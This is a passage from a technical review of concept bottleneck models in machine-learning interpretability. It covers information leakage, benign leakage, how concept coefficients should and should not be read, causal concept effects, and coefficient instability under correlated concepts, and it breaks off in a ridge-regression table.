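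The restricted model was much more sensitive. Its scores, which range from −1 to 1, dropped by 0.437, about five times as much as for a random blur. The test can therefore detect when a score depends on local evidence, though that evidence often came from the head. The CEM result fits research that Saralajew and colleagues cite, in which label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of a concept's score after the researchers deleted the relevant region.

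The audit covers one dataset and doesn't test interventions, so its argument about them is indirect. If the readout has learned to treat the "curved beak" score as evidence of a species, a user who looks at the beak and corrects the score gives the readout a number with a different meaning from the one it learned.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because concept lists are normally incomplete in practice. A model without leakage or a side channel can't use the information that such a list misses, I(Y;X|C), and will usually be less accurate. User studies suggest that people value interpretability but put accuracy first. A concept-based model that people would use therefore needs access to the missing information, and the challenge is to provide it without making human corrections ineffective.

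Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is benign leakage, a term that also covers what passes through side channels. Suppose the model's internal representation of each concept splits into a part C̄_k that a correction overwrites and a residual part R_k that it leaves alone. Let R be all the residual parts together, and let the subscript −k mean "all concepts except k". Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

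sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; C̄_k | R_k, Ĉ_−k) ≈ I(Y; C_k | C_−k)

Sufficiency means that the residual parts contain all the information about the label that the photograph adds to the true concepts. Localization means that the part a correction overwrites adds as much information about the label as the true concept would. Localization fails if the residual parts already contain a copy of the concept, because a readout can then predict the label without using the corrected value. The cat-and-dog code fails sufficiency because its message is in the two scores, and correcting both erases it.

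To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, which is the task loss after all concept scores have been set to their true values:

L_int = average of L_Y( f(g(x with C set to c)), y )

If corrections leave the residual parts alone and the readout is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach for a given encoder is the remaining uncertainty about the label, H(Y|C,R), which equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). Training can't change H(Y|C), which depends only on the data, so minimizing the loss maximizes I(Y;R|C), as sufficiency requires. Localization has no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using a concept value the correction already supplies is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

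### What the experiments on benign leakage found

The main experiments classify bird species using 22 of the 112 attributes. CBMs lost accuracy as the number of attributes fell, and those that limit task leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost the most. Espinosa Zarlenga then measured species accuracy while correcting more and more concepts at test time. CEMs and hybrid CBMs with a small side channel improved about as much as the independent CBM, or more, so leakage doesn't necessarily make corrections ineffective. But a joint CBM with logit scores, a hybrid CBM with a large side channel, and a CEM trained without random corrections gained nothing or became less accurate. With all 112 attributes, these three models improved, though less than the independent CBM.

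Adding L_int to training made these models respond to corrections. In the most striking case, a hybrid CBM with 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy before any correction, against 47.6% for the independent CBM. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with ROC-AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent CBM was with every concept corrected. For each species, its five largest coefficients mostly matched the independent CBM's.

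In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 internal units of a black-box network with true concept values during training. Although the network had no concept loss, it learned to respond to corrections, and the chosen units came to predict their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%. This supports the hypothesis that the training term encourages localization, but doesn't establish that it does so because of a preference for simple solutions.

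The findings broadly held on four other tasks. On one with only nine animal concepts, joint CBMs with soft scores and the extra loss were at first more accurate than the independent CBM, but they lost accuracy as corrections erased the leaked information. On a dataset of 717 kinds of scene with about 20 photographs each, Espinosa Zarlenga also randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed units during training to keep them from memorizing the examples.

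These experiments show that corrections can be useful even when there is leakage. They are weaker evidence about how much a real user would help. On CUB, the "corrected" value is the majority vote for the species, so it can give the model the color of a wing that is hidden in the photograph. The two sets of labels agree 82% of the time, which indicates that a person looking at the photograph would often give a different value. The accuracy gains may therefore overstate the benefit of corrections based on what is visible.

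A model's response to corrections also doesn't show that it relies mainly on its concepts. Debot and Marra point out that a model can use the concepts heavily and still get much of its information from a side channel. Before any correction, the hybrid CBM is 26 points more accurate than the independent one. The obvious source of that difference is the hybrid's 500 unnamed units, so its 22 concept scores account for only part of its predictions.

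### Corrections that reach the side channel

In most side-channel models, correcting a concept leaves the unnamed units unchanged, even if they contain related information. If a user tells the model that the breast is red, a unit that partly encodes plumage keeps its old value. Marcou and colleagues address this with residual stochastic CBMs, which treat concept logits and unnamed logits as jointly random quantities with a multivariate normal distribution. For each photograph, the encoder predicts their means and how they vary together. When a user sets concept logit z_c to a new value, the mean of an unnamed logit z_r changes to

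new mean of z_r = μ_r + (σ_rc / σ_c²) · (z_c − μ_c)

where μ_r and μ_c are the original means, σ_rc is the covariance and σ_c² is the variance of the concept logit. With invented values of μ_c = −1, μ_r = 0.5, σ_rc = 1 and σ_c² = 2, correcting the concept logit to 3 raises the unnamed logit's mean from 0.5 to 2.5. If the covariance is zero, the correction has no effect on it.

With 20 unnamed units and a version of L_int, the model reached 68.2% accuracy on birds with 22 concepts. The CEM reached 64.8%, and a similar model without unnamed units reached 49.0%. When all 22 concepts were corrected, the model's accuracy exceeded 90%. A linear readout gets 84.9% from those concepts alone, so the model combined the corrections with information from the photograph. On animals with nine concepts, it reached 91.8%, about the same as the CEM.

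The training term mattered more as the side channel grew. Without the term, correcting the concepts barely changed the accuracy when there were 500 unnamed units, but with it, 500 units worked about as well as 20. Marcou and colleagues warn that the learned covariances may be too small for a correction to change the unnamed units much. The units also remain unnamed, so a user can see that a correction affected them but not what they represent.

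### What the two sides agree on

Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign when concepts are incomplete and don't ask for its removal, but they want researchers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections ineffective, perhaps especially when test data differ from training data, and that the field needs better ways to measure benign leakage. Both sides want to control the extra information, and neither treats high accuracy as proof that a model uses its concepts.

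Espinosa Zarlenga and Saralajew and colleagues describe CUB differently because they use different labels. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the full attribute list complete, which is true of the class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues call the dataset incomplete because the attributes recorded for a single photograph often don't identify the species. Their tests of the CEM are also compatible. A CEM's prediction can improve when a user changes a concept's score by hand, even though that score hardly changes when the relevant body part disappears from view.

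They differ over how much an incomplete explanation is worth. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The second claim is too strong for a hard CBM without a side channel. Its scores and coefficients fully determine its answer of "cardinal", even though its concepts may not be enough to explain why the bird is a cardinal. In a CEM or a hybrid CBM, part of that answer comes from numbers that don't correspond to named concepts.

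## What a concept coefficient measures

The coefficient W_rk is the change in the logit of class r when the score of concept k rises by one unit and every other score stays the same. This follows from the formula of the linear readout, so it is true of every CBM with a linear readout, even one whose scores carry leaked information. In the earlier northern cardinal example, "crest" has a coefficient of 2.0, so raising the crest score from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.2 to the cardinal's logit.

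The effect on the probability also depends on the other species. The same edit raises the cardinal's probability from 84.0% to 87.6%. The blue jay has the same crest coefficient, 2.0, but its probability rises only from 3.4% to 3.6%. For small changes,

change in p_r per unit of c_k = p_r · (W_rk − Σ_s p_s · W_sk)

Here p_r is the probability of species r, and the sum is concept k's average coefficient over all species, weighted by their probabilities. A species gains probability only if its coefficient is above that average.

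### Four readings of a coefficient

The formula relates two numbers inside the model, but people who look at a coefficient usually want to know about crests. They may take "crest: 2.0" as the answer to any of four questions, but answering each one requires premises that aren't in the formula.

| Reading | Question | Further premises |
|---|---|---|
| Edit effect | How does the prediction change if a user overwrites the score? | The edit leaves all other scores and any side channel unchanged |
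| Contribution | How much of this prediction came from this concept? | The score has a meaningful zero, and there is a stated class to compare with |
| Input effect | How would the prediction change if the photograph showed the bird without a crest? | The score follows the concept in the input, and the other scores don't react |
| World effect | How would the outcome change if the concept changed in reality? | The concept causes the outcome, and the readout has isolated that cause from everything associated with it |

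The edit effect is closest to the formula, which assumes that the other concept scores stay fixed. But that isn't true of every model. In Park's latent-class models, correcting one concept also updates the probabilities of the others. If changing the crest score from 0.8 to 1 also raised the beak score by 0.1, the cardinal's logit would rise by 0.5, not by the 0.4 that the crest coefficient implies.

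An edit can also be useless even when it has exactly the predicted effect. Koh and colleagues expect edits to give meaningful results only if the predicted concepts match the true ones, which they check by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data. They add that a model can pass this check by relying on accidental correlations that the held-out data share with the training data.

The input effect involves the encoder as well as the readout. In a CBM with a linear readout and no side channel, changing the photograph changes the logit of class r by

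Δlogit_r = Σ_j W_rj · Δc_j

where Δc_j is the change in the score of concept j. The crest coefficient alone gives the right answer if the crest score moves from 0 to 1 and no other score moves. Suppose someone retouches the photograph to remove the crest. The encoder partly infers crests from red plumage, so the crest score falls only from 0.8 to 0.3, and the retouching also lowers the beak score from 0.7 to 0.5. The cardinal's logit then falls by 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2. Overwriting the crest score with 0 would have lowered it by 1.6. In models whose scores hardly respond to the visible evidence, the two effects can differ far more.

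### Units

A concept's coefficient depends on the scale of its score. If the crest score ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, its coefficient would be 0.02 instead of 2.0, and every prediction would stay the same. A larger coefficient therefore doesn't indicate a more influential concept unless the scores being compared have comparable units.

Concept coefficients can be in different units even when CBMs share a concept list. Koh and colleagues' independent readout is trained on true concept values of 0 and 1, but their sequential and joint readouts are trained on logits. If a crest's logit is typically −4 when the crest is absent and 3 when it is present, a coefficient of 0.3 changes the species logit by 2.1, slightly more than a coefficient of 2.0 does on a 0-or-1 value.

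A common remedy is to standardize each score by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation, as De Santis and colleagues do in their mechanistic CBM. Each coefficient then gives the change in the logit per standard deviation of the score. This puts the coefficients in the same units, but it makes them depend on how common a concept is as well as how strongly the model responds to it. Suppose two concepts each add 2 to a logit when present. If one occurs in half of the photographs, its standard deviation is 0.5 and its standardized coefficient is 1.0. If the other occurs in 1% of them, its standard deviation is about 0.1 and its standardized coefficient is about 0.2. The first looks five times as important, even though both add the same amount to the logit.

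Units also affect which concepts a sparse readout keeps. Multiplying a concept's score by 100 means a coefficient 100 times smaller has the same effect, so a penalty on coefficient size is less likely to remove that concept.

### Zero points

A concept's contribution, its coefficient times its score, depends on where the score's zero is set. Subtracting a constant m from the score of concept k and adding W_rk · m to the bias leaves the logit unchanged but moves that amount from the concept's contribution to the bias. The table shows the cardinal's logit for three choices of zero point. The second assumes average training scores of 0.1 for the red breast, 0.3 for the crest and 0.7 for the cone-shaped beak.

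| What a score of zero stands for | Bias | Red breast | Crest | Cone-shaped beak | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | −2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Average photograph | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Concept present | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 2.1 |

For the same model and photograph, the crest adds 1.6 to the logit compared with a bird without a crest, adds 1.0 compared with an average photograph, and subtracts 0.4 compared with a bird that certainly has one. An explanation that gives the crest's "share" without naming the comparison is therefore incomplete.

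The zero point also affects the "NOT" labels that the mechanistic CBM's explanations give to concepts with negative logits. On a standardized scale, a negative value means only that the score is below average. If a common concept has an average logit of 2, a photograph with a logit of 1 gets a negative standardized value even though the encoder gives the concept a probability of 73%.

In one of the paper's examples, the model mistakes a harmless skin lesion for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, mainly because of a high score for clustered blue-gray nests. Setting that concept to zero corrects the diagnosis. If the zero refers to the standardized logits that the readout receives, it means average evidence for such nests, not their absence.

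### Competing classes

A softmax readout adds another ambiguity. Suppose we add an arbitrary number v_k to each concept k's coefficient, using the same v_k for every class. Every class's logit then changes by the same amount, Σ_k v_k · c_k, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same.

In the bird example, the crest coefficients are 2 for the cardinal, −2 for the summer tanager and 2 for the blue jay. Adding 3 to each gives 5, 1 and 5. The tanager's coefficient is now positive, but a higher crest score still lowers the tanager's probability by as much as before. A concept can therefore lower a class's probability even in a readout that allows only positive coefficients, such as that of Yang and colleagues.

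The predictions determine only the differences between the classes' coefficients. The cardinal's crest coefficient exceeds the tanager's by 4 in both versions, so a one-unit increase in crest multiplies the odds of cardinal against tanager by e⁴, about 55.

Training with a penalty selects one of the equivalent versions, and the type of penalty determines which one. A penalty on squared coefficients selects the version in which each concept's coefficients average zero across the classes, here 1.3, −2.7 and 1.3. A penalty on absolute values selects a version in which their median is zero, here 0, −4 and 0. The mechanistic CBM uses almost entirely an absolute-value penalty. With such a penalty, the crest coefficient for cardinals would be zero, although setting the crest score to 0 still changes the prediction from cardinal to tanager. In a sparse readout with 200 species, a zero coefficient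 therefore usually means that the concept has the same coefficient for this species as for most others, not that it is irrelevant to this species.

Contributions have this ambiguity too, and so does the number of contributing concepts, which is a count of the largest contributions. Comparing two named classes removes the ambiguity. The red breast makes the largest contribution to the cardinal's logit, 1.8, but it contributes just as much to the tanager's. The crest contributes 3.2 to the cardinal's logit minus the tanager's, the beak contributes 0.7, and the red breast contributes nothing.

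### Suppressors

A concept can receive a large coefficient without being related to the label at all. Haufe and colleagues explained this in 2014 for models of brain recordings. Let s be the signal that determines the label, let d be a disturbance unrelated to it, and suppose that a model receives two scores:

c_1 = s + d, c_2 = d, y = s

The weighted sum that predicts y perfectly is c_1 − c_2, with coefficients of 1 and −1. Statisticians call c_2 a suppressor because subtracting it removes the disturbance from c_1.

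Suppose that s indicates whether the bird has a crest, d indicates whether the background is bright, and bright backgrounds mistakenly raise the crest score. Half the photographs show a crested bird, and half have a bright background, independently of whether the bird has a crest.

| Crest (s) | Bright background (d) | Crest score (c_1) | Background score (c_2) | Output (c_1 − c_2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
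| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The background score has no correlation with the label, but it still helps predict it. The crest score alone accounts for half of the variance in y, and the best weighted sum of the two scores accounts for all of it.

The coefficient of −1 is the correct edit effect, since raising the background score alone by 1 lowers the output by 1. The input effect is 0, because brightening the photograph's background raises both scores by 1 and leaves the output unchanged. Someone who took the coefficient to mean that bright backgrounds count against crested birds would report a bias that the model doesn't have.

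Each score's covariance with the output is instead positive for the crest and zero for the background, which is correct here. But covariance has the opposite weakness, because a concept can vary with the output without affecting it.

Suppressors can arise whenever two concept scores share an error, which may happen when one encoder computes both scores from the same photograph. A surprising coefficient can also come from two stability problems, correlated concepts and chance in the training sample.

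### Coefficients that change with the input

In an ordinary linear readout, a coefficient is the same for every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a more flexible model in which a neural network computes the coefficients anew for each input:

f(x) = Σ_k θ_k(x) · h_k(x)

Here h_k(x) is the score of concept k and θ_k(x) is its coefficient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that without further constraints the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, even though it still looks like a weighted sum and shows the user a list of scores and coefficients.

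Suppose F is any black-box network and the crest score is never zero. If the crest's coefficient is F(x) divided by the crest score, and all other coefficients are zero, then the weighted sum of the concept scores equals F(x) for every photograph. For a photograph with a logit of 2.1 and a crest score of 0.8, the crest coefficient is about 2.6. The explanation then attributes the entire prediction to the crest, even if F responds only to the background.

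The coefficients also no longer determine how the output responds to a change. When the input changes from x to x′, the output changes by

f(x′) − f(x) = Σ_k θ_k(x) · [h_k(x′) − h_k(x)] + Σ_k [θ_k(x′) − θ_k(x)] · h_k(x′)

The first sum is the change expected from the displayed coefficients. The second comes from changes in the coefficients. Suppose a model has one concept, and a small change to the photograph raises the concept's score from 0.8 to 0.9 while its coefficient falls from 2.0 to 1.7. If the coefficient had stayed at 2.0, the output would have risen by 0.2, but it falls from 1.6 to 1.53.

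Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require stability. For every input x there must be a number L such that, for all sufficiently close inputs x′,

‖θ(x′) − θ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

The coefficients may change by at most L times the change in the concept scores. With L = 0.1, the coefficient in the example could move by at most 0.01, and the output would rise by between 0.191 and 0.209, close to the predicted 0.2. With L = 3, the condition permits the misleading case in which the output fell. The definition allows any finite L, and L may differ from input to input, so the condition alone doesn't guarantee even that a coefficient has the right sign.

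The training penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use in practice is more demanding. It is the size of the difference

∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)

where ∇f(x) contains the rates at which the output changes with each input value, such as a pixel, and J(x) contains the rates at which the concept scores change. The second term is what the output's rates of change would be if the coefficients were constant. When the penalty is near zero, the coefficients correctly predict the response to very small changes in the input. They can still mislead about larger ones, such as removing a crest.

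On handwritten digits, a simple task, this constraint reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On two tabular datasets, one on criminal risk scores and one on breast cancer, there was a trade-off between stability and accuracy, though the penalty often improved both.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested whether the coefficients reflect importance. They removed one concept at a time by setting its coefficient to zero, and compared the resulting drop in probability with the original coefficient. A strong match is unsurprising in a model that multiplies each coefficient by its concept's score and adds the results. The test doesn't show how the prediction would change if the concept were changed in the image.

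Stable coefficients don't make the whole explanation stable, because the stability condition doesn't restrict the concept scores. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, found small changes to images that drastically altered the scores but left the prediction the same. One of the models they tested had constant coefficients, as every ordinary linear readout does, and constant coefficients satisfy the condition perfectly.

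The text model LICEM ("linearly interpretable concept embedding model") uses input-dependent coefficients without a stability term. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024) introduced it under a slightly different name. (Francesco De Santis, the first author, is not the Antonio De Santis whose group built the mechanistic CBM.) For each text, the model computes a vector for every concept, as a concept embedding model does. Small networks then use these vectors to compute a bias and, for each concept, a coefficient between −1 and 1.

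On restaurant reviews with human concept labels, the model reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for a black-box model and 71.4% for a CBM with an ordinary linear readout. The added flexibility changes what a coefficient means, because two reviews with identical concept scores can receive different coefficients and a different bias. The coefficients and bias therefore act as side channels, carrying information about the text that the scores lack.

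One of the paper's examples also shows the effect of the zero point. A reviewer praised the food but felt rushed, and the model explains its positive verdict only as "+1 Good Food". An absent concept has a score of 0, so poor service can't appear as a term in the sum, whatever its coefficient. It can lower the verdict only through the bias or the other coefficients, where a user can't identify it.

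### Changing the concept in the input

To measure an input effect directly, a researcher has to change the concept in the input and run the model again. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this idea into a definition for any image classifier f:

CaCE = E[ f(image) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(image) | do(C = 0) ]

E stands for the average over images, and do(C = 1) means someone sets the concept to "present" when the image is made, instead of selecting images that show it. Suppose bicycles often appear next to cars in the training photographs, but the classifier has learned to recognize bicycles on their own. Photographs with cars will get higher bicycle scores on average, yet erasing the cars will hardly change those scores. The causal concept effect of cars on "bicycle" is then close to zero.

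The definition assumes that one concept can change while all others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this fails when concepts exclude each other. A bird can't gain a solid blue breast and keep a solid red one, so for such attributes the effect of one concept alone has no clear meaning. The size of the effect also depends on how the images are made, since pasting a car into a photograph is different from photographing a street with a parked car.

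Goyal and colleagues tested the difference between correlation and effect on artificial images of a single bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's color, red or green. Because the researchers generated the images, they could recolor each bar and measure the true effect. They compared this effect with the difference in average output between red and green bars. They also ran TCAV, an older method that measures how sensitive the output is to movement along a concept's direction in the network's features. TCAV scores have their own scale, from 0 to 1.

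| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of color | Difference between color groups | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, color had no effect on the classifier. The group difference of 0.21 arises because 60% of the red bars were horizontal but only 40% of the green bars were, so even a perfect classifier would predict "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars. The other two rows show that color did affect the classifier when the correlation was strong, but the effect was much smaller than the group difference.

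Nobody can make such exact edits to ordinary photographs, so Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pairs that differ only in the concept. On the bars, its estimates were 0.02, 0.44 and 0.59, close to the true effects. A version that altered existing images gave 0.00, 0.04 and 0.30, far too low in the last two rows. The estimate therefore depends on the editing method. Goyal and colleagues also warn that a generator learns from the same correlated data and may add a car when the requested concept is a bicycle.

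### Effects on the model and effects in the world

A good edit of the input isn't enough to measure the world effect, which is the effect on the outcome itself rather than on the model's prediction. Koh and colleagues, who intervene only on the model, give the example of knee swelling, which often accompanies arthritis. Inducing swelling wouldn't give the patient arthritis, but a CBM can still use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong swelling score can make the prediction more accurate.

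Suppose half of the patients have arthritis, and swelling occurs in 80% of those with arthritis and 20% of those without it. A patient with swelling then has an 80% chance of arthritis, and a patient without swelling has a 20% chance. A readout that predicts arthritis from the true value of swelling will have a coefficient of ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.8. The world effect of swelling on arthritis is still zero, because changing a patient's swelling would not change whether they have arthritis.

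A concept can also have a coefficient of zero even though it affects the outcome. Suppose an old injury causes cartilage loss, and cartilage loss causes pain. If both concepts are in the list and the injury has no other route to pain, the injury's coefficient can be zero, because holding the cartilage loss score fixed blocks that route. Reading a coefficient as a concept's total effect in the world therefore requires knowing which concepts cause which others, and the training data alone are generally not enough to determine this.

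*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) measured both input effects and something close to world effects on the same texts. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews, changing one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) at a time and keeping everything else the same. A worker might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one, or delete the remark about the waiter. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five other workers then labeled every aspect of each text as positive, negative or not mentioned, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

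Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the star rating. They used only one text from each family of edits, so the training data contained no before-and-after pairs. The table shows how many stars the rating gained when an aspect changed from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in readers' rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
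| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The aspects have the same order in both columns, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. But better service moves BERT's rating 45% more than the readers', and better ambiance moves it 37% more. BERT may treat good service partly as a sign of a good restaurant in general, though some of the difference could come from averaging over different sets of reviews. If we take the estimates at face value, no single coefficient for service could express both the effect on BERT (1.42) and the effect on readers (0.98). Even the readers' column measures a real-world effect only in a narrow sense, because it shows how a text influences its readers, not how service influences the diners.

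The edits also show a limit of using one coefficient per concept. Deleting a complaint about the food raised the readers' rating by 1.37 stars, while deleting praise for it lowered the rating by 1.02. A linear readout that scores food as −1, 0 or 1 would have to predict changes of the same size for both edits.

Abraham and colleagues then tested how well existing explanation methods predict BERT's response to an edit. For each pair of texts, they compared the actual change in BERT's output with the change a method predicted, by direction, by size and by both together. One of the methods, S-Learner, comes close to a direct test of concept coefficients. It fits a logistic regression that predicts BERT's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label and measures how much the regression's output changes.

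S-Learner matched the best result on at least one measure, but a simple baseline did best overall. To predict the effect of better service, the baseline finds another real review whose labels match those of the edited text, and compares BERT's output for that review with its output for the original. Coefficients fitted to a model's outputs gave some information about input effects, but less than running the model on two suitable reviews. This result is for a regression fitted to a black-box model. A CBM's coefficients are part of the model itself, but they could still miss input effects because of the encoder.

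Francesco De Santis and colleagues, who developed LICEM, used the same reviews to test whether predictions depend on the concepts. They also report causal concept effects, but these are edit effects, apparently obtained by changing concept scores inside the model instead of rewriting reviews. With human concept labels, LICEM's effects were 0.75 for food, 0.74 for service, 0.57 for noise and 0.51 for ambiance. For the CBM with an ordinary linear readout, they were all between −0.02 and 0.01. De Santis and colleagues take the high values as evidence that the model relies on its concepts and the low ones as a possible sign of leakage. *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, a later journal article by De Santis, Bich and colleagues, describes LICEM's explanations as more "causally consistent" than existing ones.

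The high values show that the model responds to edits, which its training encouraged by randomly replacing predicted concepts with correct values. They don't show that the responses are the right size. When people rewrote the reviews, food affected BERT's rating about 2.5 times as much as noise did, and the ratio was similar for readers' ratings. In LICEM, editing the food score had only 1.3 times the effect of editing the noise score. The models predict different labels, so the ratios needn't agree exactly, but a model that overreacts to noise would also score well on a test that rewards large effects. The CBM's near-zero values are also hard to interpret, because it may have learned the task badly. Its accuracy was 17 points below the black-box model's and varied widely between training runs.

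## How stable concept coefficients are

A concept coefficient is the exact weight of a concept in one trained readout. A reader who treats it as a fact about cardinals is assuming that a new sample of photographs, or a second team of annotators, would have led to about the same number. This assumption often fails when concepts are correlated, because very different coefficients can then give nearly the same predictions.

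### Opposite signs, same predictions

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) lists "blue forehead" and "blue crown" among the most strongly correlated pairs of attributes in CUB. Suppose two readouts, each with a bias of −1, recognize a blue-headed species from these two concepts alone. Readout A has coefficients of 3 for the forehead and −1 for the crown, and readout B has −1 for the forehead and 3 for the crown. The shares of photographs are invented.

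| Blue forehead | Blue crown | Share of photographs | Logit, readout A | Logit, readout B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 49.4% | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6% | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6% | −2 | 2 |

A blue crown lowers the species' score in readout A and raises it in readout B, yet the two readouts agree on almost 99% of the photographs. In a training set of 1,000, only about 12 photographs show one feature without the other. Whether training produces a readout closer to A or to B depends on those photographs.

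### The variance inflation factor

Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor (VIF). It is easiest to derive for a least-squares regression of a target y on the concept scores:

1. Predict concept j from all the other concepts. Call the share of its variance that they account for R_j², and call the part they can't predict e_j.
2. The coefficient of concept j in the full regression equals the slope of y on e_j alone, w_j = Σ_i e_ij y_i / Σ_i e_ij², because only e_j separates this concept from the others.
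3. If the noise in y has variance σ² and is independent across examples, the variance of that slope is σ² / Σ_i e_ij².
4. With n examples and a variance of s_j² for concept j, the sum Σ_i e_ij² equals n · s_j² · (1 − R_j²).

Together these steps give

variance of w_j = σ² / (n · s_j²) × 1 / (1 − R_j²)

The last factor, the VIF, is 1 when the other concepts can't predict concept j at all. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.975 and R_j² about 0.95, so the VIF is about 20. The standard error is then √20, or about 4.5, times what it would be without the correlation, and offsetting this increase would take about 20 times as many photographs. A common rule of thumb is that a VIF above 10 indicates severe collinearity. For a logistic readout, the formula holds approximately, with each photograph weighted by p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability.

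The formula treats the concept scores as fixed. A new sample would also change the scores, which can only add to the variance, as Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*.

### Why concept lists are prone to this

Heidemann and colleagues compared about 5,100 pairs of CUB attributes and found 119 with a correlation above 0.6. Many describe the same color on neighboring parts of the body, such as yellow underparts and a yellow belly. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) had earlier found that compressing the original 312 attributes into 25 dimensions didn't reduce the accuracy of a bird classifier, which also suggests redundancy. Mutually exclusive concepts are redundant too when the list contains every option. For example, if it contains every possible bill length, the true values for each bird add up to 1,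 so any one of them can be calculated exactly from the rest and its VIF is infinite.

Concept lists written by language models contain near-synonyms. Filters that compare wording can remove these, but they can't remove concepts that merely occur together, such as "webbed feet" and "water in the background".

Class-level labels make the problem worse because all photographs of a species share one concept vector, so a CUB readout trained on them has only 200 distinct input vectors. Even if the 112 attributes were unrelated, predicting one of them from the other 111 across 200 species would give an R_j² of about 111/199 = 0.56 by chance, and a VIF of 2.3. More photographs of the same species wouldn't lower either value. A linear readout can also separate these 200 vectors perfectly, so infinitely many sets of coefficients make no errors on the training labels, and the penalty and training procedure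 determine which set results. Annotating individual photographs would supply many more distinct vectors, but Saralajew and colleagues found that such annotations often disagree with the class-level labels, so a readout fitted to them would be trained on substantially different data.

The encoder can also add correlation between concept scores. Heidemann and colleagues trained one on artificial images in which a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together or not at all. On test images where the two shapes varied independently, its accuracy was 99.5% for the torus but only 43% for the icosphere. It had apparently learned to use the torus as a proxy for the icosphere. No readout can separate two concepts if the encoder gives them the same score. Training a separate encoder for each concept, with extra weight on images that show only one of the pair, gave promising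 first results.

### Weights that stay misleading with more data

Sharma and colleagues tested linear regression on two physics datasets whose features overlap much as concepts do. The first regression used 81 properties of a material's elements to predict the temperature at which the material becomes superconducting. The second used 60 features to predict how far particles move in a simulated glass-forming liquid. They refitted each regression on 500 random resamples with ten examples per feature. Across resamples, a weight's standard deviation was often as large as its average.

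With 200 examples per feature, the weights stabilized and the models predicted well, with an R-squared of about 0.74 on both training and test data. But similar features still had large weights of opposite sign. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass are nearly the same quantity and correlate with the superconducting temperature in the same direction, yet one had a positive weight and the other a negative one. One of the largest weights belonged to a feature with a variance inflation factor of around 10,000.

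A two-concept case shows why more data doesn't help. If all variables have mean 0 and variance 1, the concepts correlate with each other at r, and they correlate with the target at ρ_1 and ρ_2, the least-squares weights are

w_1 = (ρ_1 + ρ_2) / (2(1 + r)) + (ρ_1 − ρ_2) / (2(1 − r))

w_2 = (ρ_1 + ρ_2) / (2(1 + r)) − (ρ_1 − ρ_2) / (2(1 − r))

Suppose the forehead correlates with the target at 0.60, the crown at 0.55, and the two with each other at 0.975. The first term is 0.29 and the second is 0.99, so the forehead gets a weight of 1.28 and the crown −0.70, although both concepts are good positive indicators of the species. Dividing by 1 − r magnifies the small difference between their correlations with the target about fortyfold. This calculation has no sampling error, so the crown's weight would still be negative in an infinite dataset.

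### What ridge regression repairs

Ridge regression adds a penalty of (α/2) · Σ_k w_k² to half the mean squared error. In the two formulas, this replaces 1 + r with 1 + r + α and 1 − r with 1 − r + α, which mainly shrinks the unstable second term. For the same two concepts it gives:

| α | Forehead weight | Crown weight | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
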